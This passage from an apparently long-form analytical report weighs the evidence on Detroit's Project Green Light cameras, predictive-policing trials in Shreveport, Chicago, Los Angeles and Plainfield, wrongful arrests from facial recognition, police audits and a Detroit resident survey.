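Carjacking was the only crime the evaluators believed the programme had reduced. Programme sites recorded 28 carjackings in 2017, 26 in 2018 and 15 in 2019, a fall of 46 percent over the period. Comparison properties recorded 14, 15 and 11 in the same years, a fall of 21 percent, which was close to the citywide trend.

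According to the detailed account by Circo and colleagues, the counts of 28 and 15 carjackings both cover all 700 properties that had joined the programme or would later join. Fewer than a third of these were in the programme at the end of 2017. In their summary, Circo and colleagues stress that carjackings fell despite the growth in enrolment, as if the 15 came from a much larger group of sites than the 28. The fall is less striking than that, but it is still consistent with an effect, since the largest drop came after most sites had joined.

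The numbers are also very small. If carjackings at the programme sites had fallen at the same rate as at the comparison properties, there would have been 22 in 2019 instead of 15. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large a little under half the time. The programme may well have prevented some carjackings, but these figures are weak evidence that it did.

Circo and colleagues nevertheless called continued enrolment and retention the "strongest indicators" of the programme's success. They wrote that owners had "voted" with their money, and most of the few owners they interviewed thought that joining had deterred crime. But enrolment is poor evidence about crime, because owners had other reasons to join and the figures include owners who doubted the programme. Mike Moses, who owns a liquor shop on the east side, was paying more than $300 a month when he told Ferretti and Hunter,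 in *Study* (2021), that he had the green light "just for the look" and that it was a money-making scam.

### Why the Detroit studies disagree about property crime

Circo and Edmund McGarrell, a co-author of the evaluation, also studied the businesses that joined in 2016. Their *Estimating the Impact of an Integrated CCTV Program on Crime* (2021) matched 87 of them with 201 similar businesses, based on crime in 2015 and the poverty, housing and population of the surrounding area. Circo, McGarrell and colleagues (2022) then re-examined the businesses that joined later, using a better statistical method.

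| Study | Programme sites | Comparison | Recorded property crime | Recorded disorder | Violent crime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation, 2020 | 623, joined 2017–19 | 1,136 commercial properties | Up | Up | No measurable change |
| Circo and McGarrell, 2021 | 87, joined 2016 | 201 matched businesses | Up at first, then down | Fell faster, but not significantly | Little sign of any effect |
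| Circo, McGarrell and colleagues, 2022 | 560, joined 2017–19 | 1,172 properties | Up at some sites | No significant change | No significant change |

The 2021 paper reports the programme's most favourable result, a 27 percent reduction in property crime after a year. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Micro Places*, a summary of the paper, describes an immediate rise of nearly 40 percent in property crime reports, an increase that had almost disappeared by 2017. Property crime and disorder then fell about 2.5 percent a month faster than at the matched businesses, which compounds to about 26 percent over twelve months.

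Much of the 27 percent reduction may be the initial 40 percent spike in reports fading. A site whose reports rise by 40 percent and then fall by 27 percent ends up about where it started (1.40 × 0.73 = 1.02). This calculation isn't proof, because the 27 percent is relative to the matched businesses, but Circo and colleagues later described reports as slowly subsiding from the same spike to their level before the programme.

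The later studies show a rise without the fall for several reasons. The 2016 group consisted mostly of petrol stations, liquor shops and convenience stores, and much of the change happened at petrol stations. By 2019 more than half of the new members were churches, clinics, blocks of flats and similar sites. The 2021 paper covered everything within 200 feet of a site, including the pavement and perhaps the shop next door, whereas the 2020 evaluation covered only the first 10 feet. The police also changed their records system in 2016, so the researchers had no data on the later joiners from before December of that year. A site that joined in early 2017 therefore had almost no earlier data for comparison.

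The 2020 evaluation also used a rougher comparison. The programme group included blocks of flats, but the comparison properties were all on land zoned for business and had much less crime. The calculation partly compared sites that joined later with sites that had already joined, which distorts the later sites' results if the programme is still changing recorded crime at the earlier ones. The 2022 paper avoided this by sorting the sites into 11 groups by the quarter in which they joined, and comparing each group only with properties outside the programme at the time. The rise in disorder was then no longer significant. The finding on violent crime was the same all three times.

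Circo and colleagues think recorded property crime rose because owners reported more of it, and some owners said so in interviews. The call records fit this explanation less well. In the 2016 group, calls that officers initiated went up at the programme sites and stayed level elsewhere, according to CrimeSolutions, a US justice department website that rates crime programmes. Calls from citizens changed little in either place. The extra records may therefore come largely from extra police visits, since an officer who stops by twice a week will hear about thefts the owner would never have phoned in, and may come across offences nobody would have reported. If so, the records at these sites partly measure police attention, as in the feedback loops that Lum and Isaac described for prediction software.

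### One set of findings, several stories

The justice department first rated the programme in July 2024. CrimeSolutions' *Program Profile* (2024) rated it "No Effects", based only on the 2021 paper. The reviewers found no significant effect on violent crime or disorder, but they credited the programme with a significant reduction in property crime after one year.

Detroit's police chief, James White, objected that the rating relied on data from 2016 to 2018, when the programme had about 200 sites, and said it now had over 800. He also pointed to the 27 percent fall in property crime, arguing that some property crimes lead to violence, as when an owner catches someone stealing a car. Eric Williams of the Detroit Justice Center called the rating "exactly what people in the city have been saying", and the activist Tawana Petty said the data disproved law enforcement's theory. Fox 2 Detroit reported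 all three comments in *Detroit police chief defends Project Greenlight after DOJ calls it ineffective*.

White was right that the rating rested on old data from a small group of sites. But the Michigan State evaluation had already covered sites that joined up to 2019, and it also showed no change in violent crime. The justice department has since added the 2022 paper, and CrimeSolutions now rates the programme "Ineffective for reducing reported disorder and violent crime" and judges the evidence on property crime insufficient to rate. The new rating weakens White's objection and removes the one result he liked. It does not cover the programme's performance since 2019, and Petty's "disproving" is too strong because the studies could have missed a small effect.

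Moussa Bazzi, the station owner who had praised the green light in earlier interviews, rejected the rating. He said in Fox 2 Detroit's *‘No effect’* that the "smash and grabs stopped" when his light went up in 2016, and he advised researchers to talk to people who are out after five or six in the evening. His experience fits the research better than he thought, because smash-and-grabs are property crimes, he joined early, and he runs petrol stations, where the 2021 paper found most of the change.

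The 2020 evaluation had drawn much the same response. Craig, who was still chief when it came out, told Ferretti and Hunter that nobody can know how many robbers see the light and drive on, because they don't come to the police station to report it. Researchers can't count those robbers directly, but if there were many, the sites would have fewer robberies than similar places without a light. Councilwoman Raquel Castañeda-López said the lack of clear results reaffirmed her hesitations, and she wanted $40 million of the police budget to go to social services. McGarrell saw "promising evidence" but thought one study in one city settled little.

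Press accounts of Ferretti and Hunter's article differed. One website reposted it under a headline about the programme's probable contribution to a "significant" decline in crime. Deadline Detroit told readers that the research had "concluded very little".

City officials have mostly kept using citywide totals, which cannot separate the cameras' effect from other influences on crime. In March 2019, Craig told the police board that carjackings were down 53 percent on the same time a year earlier and gave Project Green Light much of the credit, according to WWJ's *Detroit Police Chief Says Carjackings Down*. That was 31 fewer carjackings, and by the end of the year the fall had shrunk to 23 percent. Michigan Public's *Detroit has decline in violent crime, increase in carjackings in 2022* (2023) reported that carjackings rose by 21 percent in 2022. The programme was larger than ever that year,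 but city officials did not blame it for the increase.

Early in 2025 the City of Detroit announced that carjackings had dropped by 71 percent since 2015, "when Project Green Light began". The City of Detroit's *Chapter 8*, part of a guide to the city's policies, lists the same 71 percent among the results of the community violence intervention programme. Both programmes may have helped, but they can't each account for the whole drop. Mayor Duggan was more careful later that year in CBS News' *Detroit mayor, police chief tout fewer homicides, shootings and carjackings*, where he shared the credit among Project Green Light, gunshot detectors, the police command centre, other law enforcement agencies and community groups.

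### Solving crimes

The police also responded to the federal rating by saying that the programme is meant to "prevent, detect, and solve crime" and that the evaluators had looked only at prevention. This is a fair criticism of the rating, since a camera that fails to deter a robber can still help a detective find him, but officials had promoted the programme largely as a way to prevent crime.

The usual measure is the clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes that police count as solved, usually by an arrest. Circo and colleagues calculated it for 2017 to 2019:

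| Crime | Cleared, Green Light-related | Cleared, elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carjacking | 26 of 68 (38%) | 135 of 722 (19%) |
| Robbery | 59 of 404 (15%) | 735 of 6,487 (11%) |
| Non-fatal shooting | 20 of 66 (30%) | 412 of 1,700 (24%) |
| Homicide | 5 of 11 (45%) | 299 of 706 (42%) |

The differences were statistically significant for carjacking and robbery but not for shootings and homicides. The robbery clearance rates of 11 and 15 percent describe different places in the same three years, although the researchers wrote in their summary that clearances had increased, which reads like a change over time.

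Video very likely helps, but the way the researchers chose cases probably exaggerates how much. They counted an incident near a Green Light site as related to the programme only if one of its cameras had produced some video evidence, so this group contains more than its share of cases with good evidence. The comparison cases came from far away and could include incidents on dark side streets with no witnesses.

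Even if the programme caused the whole difference, that would be about 13 more carjackings and 13 more robberies cleared over three years. Clearing those cases would matter a great deal to the 26 victims, but it would have little effect on the figures for a city with thousands of robberies.

Police cleared 12.7 percent of serious crimes at Green Light sites when a specialist team came to collect video, and 5.1 percent when it did not. But the team came in about 15 percent of cases, when investigators already thought there was useful footage, so the gap may reflect which cases were selected. The court evidence is even more limited, because only 23 Green Light cases had reached a verdict or plea. Of those, 19 (83 percent) ended in a guilty plea or verdict, compared with 73 percent of other cases.

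The police have said that their own analysis shows Green Light cases with video close more often and more quickly than other cases. According to a reporter's account published by 1619 Education, they could not say how often anyone in the real-time crime centre sees a crime as it happens. The evidence is therefore stronger for the recordings than for the live monitoring, yet the live connection to the police is what distinguishes a Green Light site from a shop with its own good camera.

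There is less evidence that facial recognition reduces crime. Detroit's weekly figures count leads, not solved crimes, and the police there now make too few searches to affect the city's crime rate. In London, the Metropolitan Police's arrest count is evidence that live facial recognition finds wanted people, but not that it reduces crime. The force also reported a fall in crime in Croydon. To learn whether the cameras caused it, researchers would need to compare Croydon with several similar town centres without them and check whether offenders had moved a few streets away.

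### Trials of crime prediction

Predictive policing is easier to test than a camera programme, because a police force can randomly choose which districts get the forecasts. The police in Shreveport, Louisiana, did this in 2012. Priscillia Hunt, Jessica Saunders and John Hollywood of the research institute RAND evaluated the trial in *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014). They describe it as the first published randomised trial of predictive policing.

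The police paired up six districts and randomly chose one from each pair to receive maps of predicted crime. Analysts divided the three chosen districts into squares 400 feet across and estimated each square's chance of having at least one property crime in the next month. They coloured a square orange if the chance was 40 to 60 percent and red if it was higher. The other three districts got ordinary maps of recent crimes. Officers in both groups received overtime money for special operations against property crime, so the trial compared two ways of choosing where to send extra police.

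Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood found no statistical evidence that crime fell further in the districts with forecasts. The trial covered only six districts, so they could have missed a real effect. The police also carried out the plan unevenly. Commanders never held the monthly meetings where they were supposed to agree on tactics, and officers' hours on the project fell by more than 60 percent during the trial.

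A more encouraging result came in the first four months, when two of the districts with forecasts, both under the same command, had 35 percent less property crime than their comparison districts. Officers there patrolled in pairs, did not have to answer routine calls, and stopped people who were breaking local ordinances or seemed suspicious. They asked most of those they stopped for information about local crimes, and searched those who had warrants or serious records. The third district put in fewer hours and concentrated on drugs and truancy, and its crime rate did not change significantly. The benefit also declined when the hours did. The reduction may therefore have come from the amount and style of policing, which residents would notice much more than the forecasts.

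Mohler and colleagues reported a better result from Los Angeles in 2015. Officers there made extra patrols in small areas chosen by either software like PredPol's or a human crime analyst. The software was better at identifying risky places, and the patrols it guided reduced crime in comparison with those guided by analysts. Some of the researchers had developed the software, so although the field experiment shouldn't be dismissed, it would be good for an independent team to repeat it.

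Academics don't always distinguish between these trials. Jorgensen and colleagues cite RAND's work in Shreveport and Chicago as evidence that tools "such as" PredPol have not prevented crime. Neither city was testing PredPol. Shreveport's analysts built their own model, and Chicago used a list that scored people rather than places. Jorgensen and colleagues also cite the Los Angeles trial and a 2024 review by Lee, Bradford and Posch as evidence of more accurate forecasts. Forecasts can improve without affecting crime, because any effect also depends on what officers do when they arrive.

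*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) studied the first version of Chicago's heat list, from 2013, which contained 426 people ranked largely by whom they had been arrested with. Headquarters sent the names to district commanders and let them decide what to do. The researchers compared the people on the list with others who had similar criminal histories, social networks and demographics. Being on the list made no difference to a person's chance of becoming a victim of a shooting or homicide, and the city's homicide trend did not change either. But people on the list were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggest that some officers had used the list as a source of suspects.

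The main finding was that people on the list were no more likely to be victims than people at similar risk who weren't on it. This shows that listing someone did not protect them, but it doesn't test whether the list found the right people. Even an accurate list would contain few future killers, since someone at very high risk of committing homicide might have a 1 percent chance of doing so in a year. Journalists often misread the finding. Fortune (2016) described the comparison group as "other individuals", and Fox News' *Chicago police push back on criticism of crime prediction system* gave a similar account, so readers could easily conclude that the software had picked people at random.

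Campaigners and officials each read the RAND study in the way that suited them. Statewatch (2016), a civil liberties group, published the conclusion that predictive policing "predicts the police, not the crime". That is a fair criticism as far as the arrests go, but the study did not measure the harassment that the same article alleged. The Chicago police replied that RAND had evaluated "a very early version" of the list, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. White made the same defence in Detroit eight years later. It may be true each time, but a force that keeps changing its programme can always make it, and it would be more persuasive with an evaluation of the newer version. An alderman, Ariel Reboyras, told ABC7 Chicago that the list "does work", because taking one person off the street probably removes a lot of guns. Hollywood told the same station that nobody should be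 surprised when merely handing out a list achieves little.

### The Plainfield check

PredPol changed its name to Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. Shortly before it closed, reporters tested its forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people. Such forecasts are normally hard to check because if police visit a predicted place and no crime happens, the forecast may have been wrong or the visit may have prevented the crime. Plainfield's police had bought the software but hardly used it. Officers had been to only 129 of the 23,760 predicted places, and the department said those visits were coincidental. The other 23,631 forecasts could be checked without patrols affecting the result.

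The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) counted a forecast as correct if the predicted type of crime occurred during the predicted shift, within a box slightly larger than the company's own. Fewer than half a percent of the forecasts were correct. The rate was 0.6 percent for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1 percent for burglaries.

These rates would have been low for any system that made so many forecasts. The software issued about 80 a day, in a city with about one crime a day of the types it was meant to predict. Even if one forecast had matched each of those crimes, only about 1.4 percent of the forecasts would have been correct.

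The share of crimes that the software predicted is more informative. It predicted 34 of 336, or 10 percent, which The Markup thought slightly better than throwing darts at a map. That seems too harsh for robberies and assaults, of which the software predicted 20 of 139. Plainfield covers about six square miles, and the nine or so boxes active at any moment for these crimes covered roughly 2 percent of it, so random boxes would have predicted about three. But any experienced officer could also do better than random boxes. Ana Lalley, the police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote in a 2019 thesis that her officers believed they could make similar predictions themselves.

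Police officers gave some of the most sceptical accounts of the software. "I don't believe we really used it that often, if at all", Captain David Guarino told The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023). He thought the money, $20,500 for the first year, might have gone instead to the department's summer mentoring programme for children. The company's website, however, still featured a retired Plainfield sergeant describing a robbery 10 feet from a predicted spot and praising "our successes". Guarino did not know of the incident. With 80 boxes predicted a day, a crime near one of them was bound to happen at some point.

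The criminologist David Weisburd, who had reviewed an early paper by two of the company's founders, warned that a wrong forecast can do more than waste an officer's time, because "bad things could happen" where police go without a reason. Forecasts can also guide responses other than patrols. In Newark, New Jersey, analysts used risk terrain modelling, which relates crimes to features of the surroundings, and found that many aggravated assaults happened on vacant lots. A housing organisation used the results to decide where to build affordable homes, and community groups turned other lots into well-lit green spaces. Detroit's police had used the same technique to identify streets with petrol stations, bars and convenience stores as the riskiest, and the city responded by installing cameras.

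## Records of error: wrongful arrests, audits and how each side explains them

Detroit's police have arrested at least three people after misidentifying them in facial recognition searches: Michael Oliver in 2019, Robert Williams in 2020 and Porcha Woodruff in 2023. All three are Black, and all three sued. Their lawsuits made many details of routine police work public, although a complaint contains only the plaintiff's account.

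### Three arrests in Detroit

In May 2019 a teacher was filming a crowd of students from a car outside a school when a man in a red hooded top reached in, snatched the phone and threw it away. The teacher recovered it with the recording intact. According to *Plaintiff's First Amended Complaint*, by Oliver's lawyers Robinson, McNeal and Kuhn (2021), the teacher told police that the thief was a former student, offered a possible first name, and later named a current student who had been standing beside the thief.

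Detective Donald Bussa followed up neither lead, according to the complaint. He sent the department's analysts an enlarged still that cut off the top of the thief's head, and the search returned Oliver's photograph. Another investigator showed the teacher six photographs, and the teacher picked Oliver. In his warrant request, Bussa called the search result a "hit" and left out the former student. On 31 July an officer stopped Oliver on his way to work, and police held him for more than two days. In September the prosecutor and Oliver's lawyer compared the two pictures and saw two different men. Oliver has tattoos all over his arms, and the thief had none. The prosecutor had the charges dismissed, but Oliver had already lost his job.

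Williams's case started with watches stolen from a Shinola shop in 2018. The shop's security video was grainy and never showed the thief's face clearly, as Michigan Public (2021) reported from the lawsuit. The software matched it to an outdated driver's licence photograph of Williams, and a witness again picked the wrong man from six photographs. Police arrested Williams in January 2020 and kept him in an overcrowded cell for 30 hours. The department had stopped allowing face searches in theft cases four months earlier, but nobody had reviewed the warrants based on older searches.

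Police arrested Woodruff under the new policy in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant. They were investigating a carjacking and had run video from a petrol station through the software. According to the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), which supported her lawsuit, the woman in the picture was looking sideways and wore a hat that hid her eyebrows and forehead. The search returned 73 candidates. Analysts passed on a 2019 photograph of Woodruff, and the carjacking victim picked her from a line-up. The investigating officer realised the mistake on first seeing her in custody.

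| | Oliver | Williams | Woodruff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image searched | Still from the victim's phone | Shop's security video | Petrol station's security video |
| Green Light camera? | No | No sign of one | Unclear |
| Software's error | Returned an innocent lookalike | Returned an innocent lookalike from an old photograph | Returned 73 candidates, including Woodruff |
| Investigators' errors | Poor image, ignored leads, relied on line-up | Poor image, relied on line-up | Poor image, relied on line-up |
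| Lawsuit | Settled | $300,000 and new rules | Lost in August 2025 |

The software made the kind of errors that its makers and users expect. It finds similar faces, so at least 72 of the 73 candidates in Woodruff's case had to be the wrong person. If police in Michigan had never photographed the real suspect after an arrest, all 73 were wrong. People then chose one candidate, and others treated a witness's agreement as proof.

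Opponents often link these arrests to Project Green Light. In an essay for Public Seminar, Vince Carducci wrote that the programme's surveillance technologies had led to the accusations against Oliver and Williams. The department that runs Green Light also ran the searches, but one picture came from a victim's phone and the other from a shop's security system. Woodruff's case might be more closely connected, since many petrol stations have Green Light cameras, but the ACLU's brief mentions only "a business's security camera".

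### Why the line-ups failed

A witness's choice normally adds evidence because the witness knows something the police don't. It adds much less when software has already picked the suspect for looking like the offender. In an invented example, police put 200 suspects in line-ups, 100 of them guilty, and witnesses pick out 60 of the guilty ones. Witnesses might also pick seven of the innocent suspects if these look no more like the offender than anyone else in the line-up, so about 90 percent of the suspects they pick are guilty. If the innocent suspects are lookalikes from a face search, witnesses might pick 40 of them, and only 60 percent of the suspects they pick are guilty.

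Margaret Bull Kovera, an expert witness for Williams, made the same point about his line-up. The software had selected his picture from millions, while a detective had chosen the other five from photos the police had saved. Williams was therefore very probably the best match of the six, regardless of who had stolen the watches. James White, then Detroit's police chief, conceded after Woodruff's arrest that going straight from a search to a line-up can "taint" the result.

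The courts have not settled how much weight to give such a line-up. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Judge Judith Levy ruled against Woodruff in August 2025, partly because the officer did not immediately know of evidence ruling her out as an accomplice. Her lawyer said he would appeal. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit go ahead against a detective who allegedly relied on a face match alone. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Detroit's officers had a line-up as well as a match, so a ruling on a match alone would not necessarily have helped Woodruff.

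### Craig's 96 percent, and whose faces the police searched

In June 2020 Chief James Craig estimated that the software, used on its own, would pick the wrong person "96 percent of the time". The ACLU of Michigan soon called this an admission of "a 96 percent error rate", and Oliver's lawyers wrote that the device had "only a 4% accuracy rate".

Both versions go too far. Craig's figure was a rough estimate for a use of the software that his department's policy forbade. It is also about what any search that returns a long list would produce. If a search returns 25 different people, at least 24 of them (96 percent) are the wrong person, however good the software is. The figure does not show how often police still have the wrong person after an analyst has checked the list. That error rate matters more, and research cited in the ACLU's brief gives reason to worry about it. In that research,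 human operators made mistakes about half the time when deciding which face on a candidate list matched the picture.

BridgeDetroit counted 69 facial recognition searches in the department's weekly reports from part of 2021. The police were looking for a Black suspect in 68 of them and for a woman in seven. Project Green Light cameras supplied 29 of the images and social media supplied 25. Analysts found no match in 26 searches.

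Phil Mayor of the ACLU of Michigan said the police were using the technology "almost exclusively against Black men". David Martin, an urban studies professor at Wayne State University who worked on a federally sponsored crime reduction project in the city, saw "a pretty judicious use" in the same reports, since the searches covered only about 1 percent of the year's violent crimes. Mayor was judging who the suspects were, and Martin how often the police ran searches. The city is about 80 percent Black, so searches spread evenly over its residents would have produced about 55 Black suspects out of 69, compared with the actual 68. To tell whether the actual figure reflects a bias in choosing cases, one would need the race of suspects in similar cases where the police had a usable picture but did not run a search.

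The reports show that Green Light cameras supplied 42 percent of the images used in the face searches. They don't show how many of the 43 leads were correct.

### The Williams settlement

Williams settled with the city in June 2024. ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft* quotes him as welcoming the safeguards, though he would have preferred the police to "not use it at all". The agreement, attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024), deals directly with the line-up problem:

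- Before a line-up, a supervisor must confirm that reliable evidence other than the face search connects the suspect to the crime.
- Police may not arrest someone on the strength of a search and a line-up together. They need further independent evidence.
- The line-up may not include the photograph that the search returned. An officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect must show the pictures one at a time.
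- The analyst's report must include the original image, list any changes to it, and give the dates of other photographs of the same person in the database.
- If prosecutors charge anyone in a case where police used a search, they must receive the report.

The rule about other photographs is clever because if the database holds five pictures of a man and only the oldest resembles the suspect, the police probably have the wrong man. In the past, the software didn't show the newer pictures or warn the user that they existed.

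Officers who break the policy face dismissal, and the court can enforce the agreement until June 2028. The policy also requires weekly and annual reports to the Board of Police Commissioners, but the weekly reports count searches and leads, so readers cannot use them to check whether detectives obeyed the line-up rules.

The ACLU's April 2026 list of wrongful arrests contains no Detroit case after Woodruff's. LaDonna Crutchfield sued over a January 2024 arrest that she blamed on facial recognition, but the police denied using it.

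### The count elsewhere

The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) put the number of known victims nationwide at 15 in June. Osorio is not among the 14 people the organisation had named in April, so the total may now be 16. Counts differ because compilers know about and accept different cases. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, had found at least nine by March, according to its *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. The AI Incident Database lists Francisco Arteaga, who spent four years in detention in New Jersey, as a victim of misidentification, but the ACLU's list omits him.

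In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, the ACLU's April list, Yu and Wessler traced at least seven cases to line-ups that followed a facial recognition search. In others, an officer only compared two pictures and thought they looked alike. This happened to Kimberlee Williams, a white grandmother from Oklahoma who spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator had emailed the suspect's picture to a national list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a search and sent back her name. The detectives didn't know who had run the search or how.

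Distance alone should have raised doubts in several of these cases. Robert Dillon lived more than 300 miles from the Florida restaurant where a man had tried to lure a child. An employee had called the suspect a regular, and a search of number-plate cameras found no trace of Dillon's car nearby. McConvey (2026) reported in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* that Angela Lipps of Tennessee spent six months in jail in a case brought by North Dakota police, who, according to her complaint, had no corroborating evidence. In New York, police looking for a man 5 feet 6 inches tall arrested Trevis Williams, who is 6 feet 2.

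In Britain's best-known case, a live facial recognition system in central London flagged Shaun Thompson, a community worker who campaigns against knife crime, and police stopped him in 2024. The system had mistaken him for his brother, who was on the watchlist, according to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*. The usual safeguards may not prevent this kind of error. Brothers often look alike, so a higher threshold may not separate them, and an officer comparing Thompson with the watchlist picture would have seen the same resemblance.

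Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Metropolitan Police's policy in the High Court and lost on 21 April 2026. They had argued that the policy gave officers too much discretion, not that live recognition was unlawful in itself, according to a second CMS article. The judges said that the risk of racial discrimination had been "no more than faintly asserted", according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. The ruling therefore supports the written policy but provides little evidence about the system's accuracy. Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that an appeal would follow.

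### Does the software misidentify some groups more often?

Most of the known American victims are Black, and their lawyers usually cite studies from 2018 and 2019 to explain why. The 2018 study, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, found error rates of up to 34 percent for darker-skinned women, but it tested programs that classified people by sex from photographs. That is a different task from matching faces, so the study does little to explain mistaken matches. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested face matching and found that some algorithms misidentified Asian and Black people up to 100 times as often as white men, though the gap varied greatly with the algorithm and the type of search.

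Some later figures are more extreme. The ACLU's brief cites a 2024 report by the US Commission on Civil Rights, in which some algorithms were over 3,000 times as likely to produce a false match for older Black women as for younger Eastern European men. The practical effect of this ratio depends on the underlying rate. If an algorithm wrongly matched one in ten million pairs of the men, for example, it would wrongly match about three in 10,000 pairs of the women. A search for one of the women through a million photographs of similar women would then produce about 300 false matches, while an equivalent search for one of the men would probably produce none.

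Britain's National Physical Laboratory has tested the software that British police use. The Metropolitan Police relies on the laboratory's 2023 test to claim that live recognition treats ethnic groups equally at a threshold of 0.6 or more. At lower thresholds, the laboratory found more false matches for Black people. A later test, which the government published in December 2025, found much larger gaps in the software used for retrospective searches of the Police National Database. At one low threshold, searches for people who were not in the database wrongly returned someone for 0.04 percent of white faces, 4 percent of Asian faces and 5.5 percent of Black faces. For Black women the figure was 9.9 percent.

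Police leaders had responded to these findings by raising the threshold for a possible match. The share of searches that produced one then fell from 56 to 14 percent, forces complained, and the leaders lowered the threshold again. The government said it had bought a better algorithm. Jorgensen and colleagues remark that recent events have called earlier British assurances about fairness into question. This episode is a good reason to doubt those assurances, because the police had a technical remedy for much of the disparity and gave it up to get more leads.

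### What inspectors found in the prediction programmes

A wrong prediction about a person is harder to prove than a wrong facial recognition match. Oliver could show that he was not the man in the video, but someone with a high risk score who never shoots anybody has not disproved the score. Official audits therefore looked at how the police had compiled and used their lists.

Chicago's inspector general reported on the heat list and a related risk model in January 2020, two months after the police had shut them down. By 2017 the city had published scores for nearly 400,000 people, up from 426 names in the first version. The inspector found that the scores were unreliable, that officers lacked proper training in using them, and that the police poorly controlled who could see them. The inspector also found that arrests could count against people who had not been convicted, which matters for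 fairness because an arrest requires much less evidence than a conviction.

In March 2019, the Los Angeles Police Department's inspector general reviewed Operation LASER's list of "chronic offenders". About 44 percent of the people on it had at most one arrest for a violent crime, and about half had no arrest for a gun crime. Police stations had also applied the criteria inconsistently. Many of the programme's targets did not fit the description of violent repeat offenders, although its promoters had compared it to a surgeon removing a tumour. The department's data were too poor for the inspector general to establish whether the place-based forecasts had worked.

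These audits covered all or a large part of a list, so they avoided the main weakness of evidence from lawsuits. They still couldn't show how many people had suffered a needless stop or visit because of a score.

### Bad detective work, or a predictable harm?

Detroit's officials mostly blamed the investigators. Andrew Rutebuka, who managed the crime intelligence unit, said of Oliver's case that "the due diligence of comparing the photographs wasn't quite done". Craig said the arrest came before the department had its policy, and Captain Aric Tosqui pointed to later safeguards that limited searches to violent crimes and required a second analyst and a supervisor's signature. Much of the record supports them. A detective had a possible name for the thief and did not need a face search, and the software did not cause him to leave that name out of a warrant request.

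The ACLU called the same policy "a fig leaf", and its lawyers say wrongful arrests are "a predictable consequence" of police using the technology. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, wants a ban and argues that officers routinely ignore the rule that a match is only a lead. The ACLU of Maryland adds that in most of the known cases police had received this warning and made the arrest anyway; the notice on Oliver's lead report was in capital letters.

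Wessler (2024) argues in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* that obeying the warning can make things worse. An officer who looks for confirmation will often hold a line-up, the witness will pick the lookalike, and everyone will be more confident in the mistake. The detective also receives one name and never sees the other 72 candidates, some of whom may look just as much like the suspect.

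Woodruff's case is the best evidence against the officials' early explanation. The police were investigating a violent crime, as the 2019 policy required, and the policy's extra checks were already in place, but she still went to jail. Her case leaves open whether a stricter rule could work, because the 2019 policy still let detectives go from a search to a line-up to a warrant, which the 2024 settlement no longer allows.

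It is too early to say whether the new rules have worked. Craig said police ran about 500 searches in the first two years, probably including the ones that led to the wrongful arrests of Oliver and Williams. That is about one known wrongful arrest per 250 searches. At that rate, the nine searches of 2025 would have led to about 0.04 wrongful arrests, so a year without one was very likely even under the old rules.

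A better test would compare police forces that make many searches. If the officials are right, wrongful arrests per search should become rare where a force enforces rules like Detroit's and remain more common where officers get only a printed warning. If the opponents are right, the rate should stay about the same under any rules that still let police use a search to find their first suspect. Indiana has put a protection like Detroit's into state law, so it may eventually allow such a comparison.

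Researchers would need much better records to count the wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition. Miami's police ran 2,500 searches between 2020 and 2024, leading to at least 186 arrests, and told fewer than 7 percent of defendants about the technology, according to a *Washington Post* investigation summarised by the AI Incident Database. Defendants who don't know about a search can't blame it for their arrest, and an innocent person who takes a plea bargain may never be counted. The 15 or 16 known wrongful arrests are therefore a minimum.

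News reports also seldom cover the successes, such as when a detective uses a search to find a gunman, or checks a false lead and drops it after an hour. No one knows how many wrongful arrests the same detectives would have made without the software. Witnesses were picking innocent people from line-ups long before police had face searches, and a search that replaced a weaker lead could in principle have prevented some of those mistakes.

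Detroit should have some of the missing information. The settlement gave the police 180 days to audit every case between February 2017 and August 2023 in which a face search produced a lead and an arrest or warrant followed. For each case, the auditors had to record whether there had been a line-up and what independent evidence the detectives had. The police had to tell prosecutors about any case without independent evidence. The results were due by the end of 2024, but the police do not appear to have published them, and the agreement does not require them to.

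## Surveys: how many people approve, and who they are

The best evidence of what Detroit's more than 600,000 residents think of the technology comes from the Detroit Metro Area Communities Study, a panel that University of Michigan researchers have surveyed since 2016. The lawsuits brought by Oliver, Williams and Woodruff are no guide to wider opinion. The researchers recruit panel members by drawing home addresses at random, so people with strong opinions can't simply volunteer, as they can at a public meeting. They usually also weight the answers, counting some respondents for more than others so that the totals match the city's mix of age, race, sex, education and income.

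### What Detroit residents told the panel

In a summer 2021 survey of 1,898 Detroit residents, 42 percent said a greater police presence in their neighbourhood would make them feel safer, and 10 percent said less safe (U-M Poverty Solutions, *Majority of Detroiters want police reform, many also want increased police presence*). Seventy-nine percent wanted the police to train officers in nonviolent methods. Since 79 and 42 add up to 121, at least a fifth of residents both wanted this reform and would have felt safer with more police around. Only 45 percent agreed that the police in their neighbourhood could be trusted.

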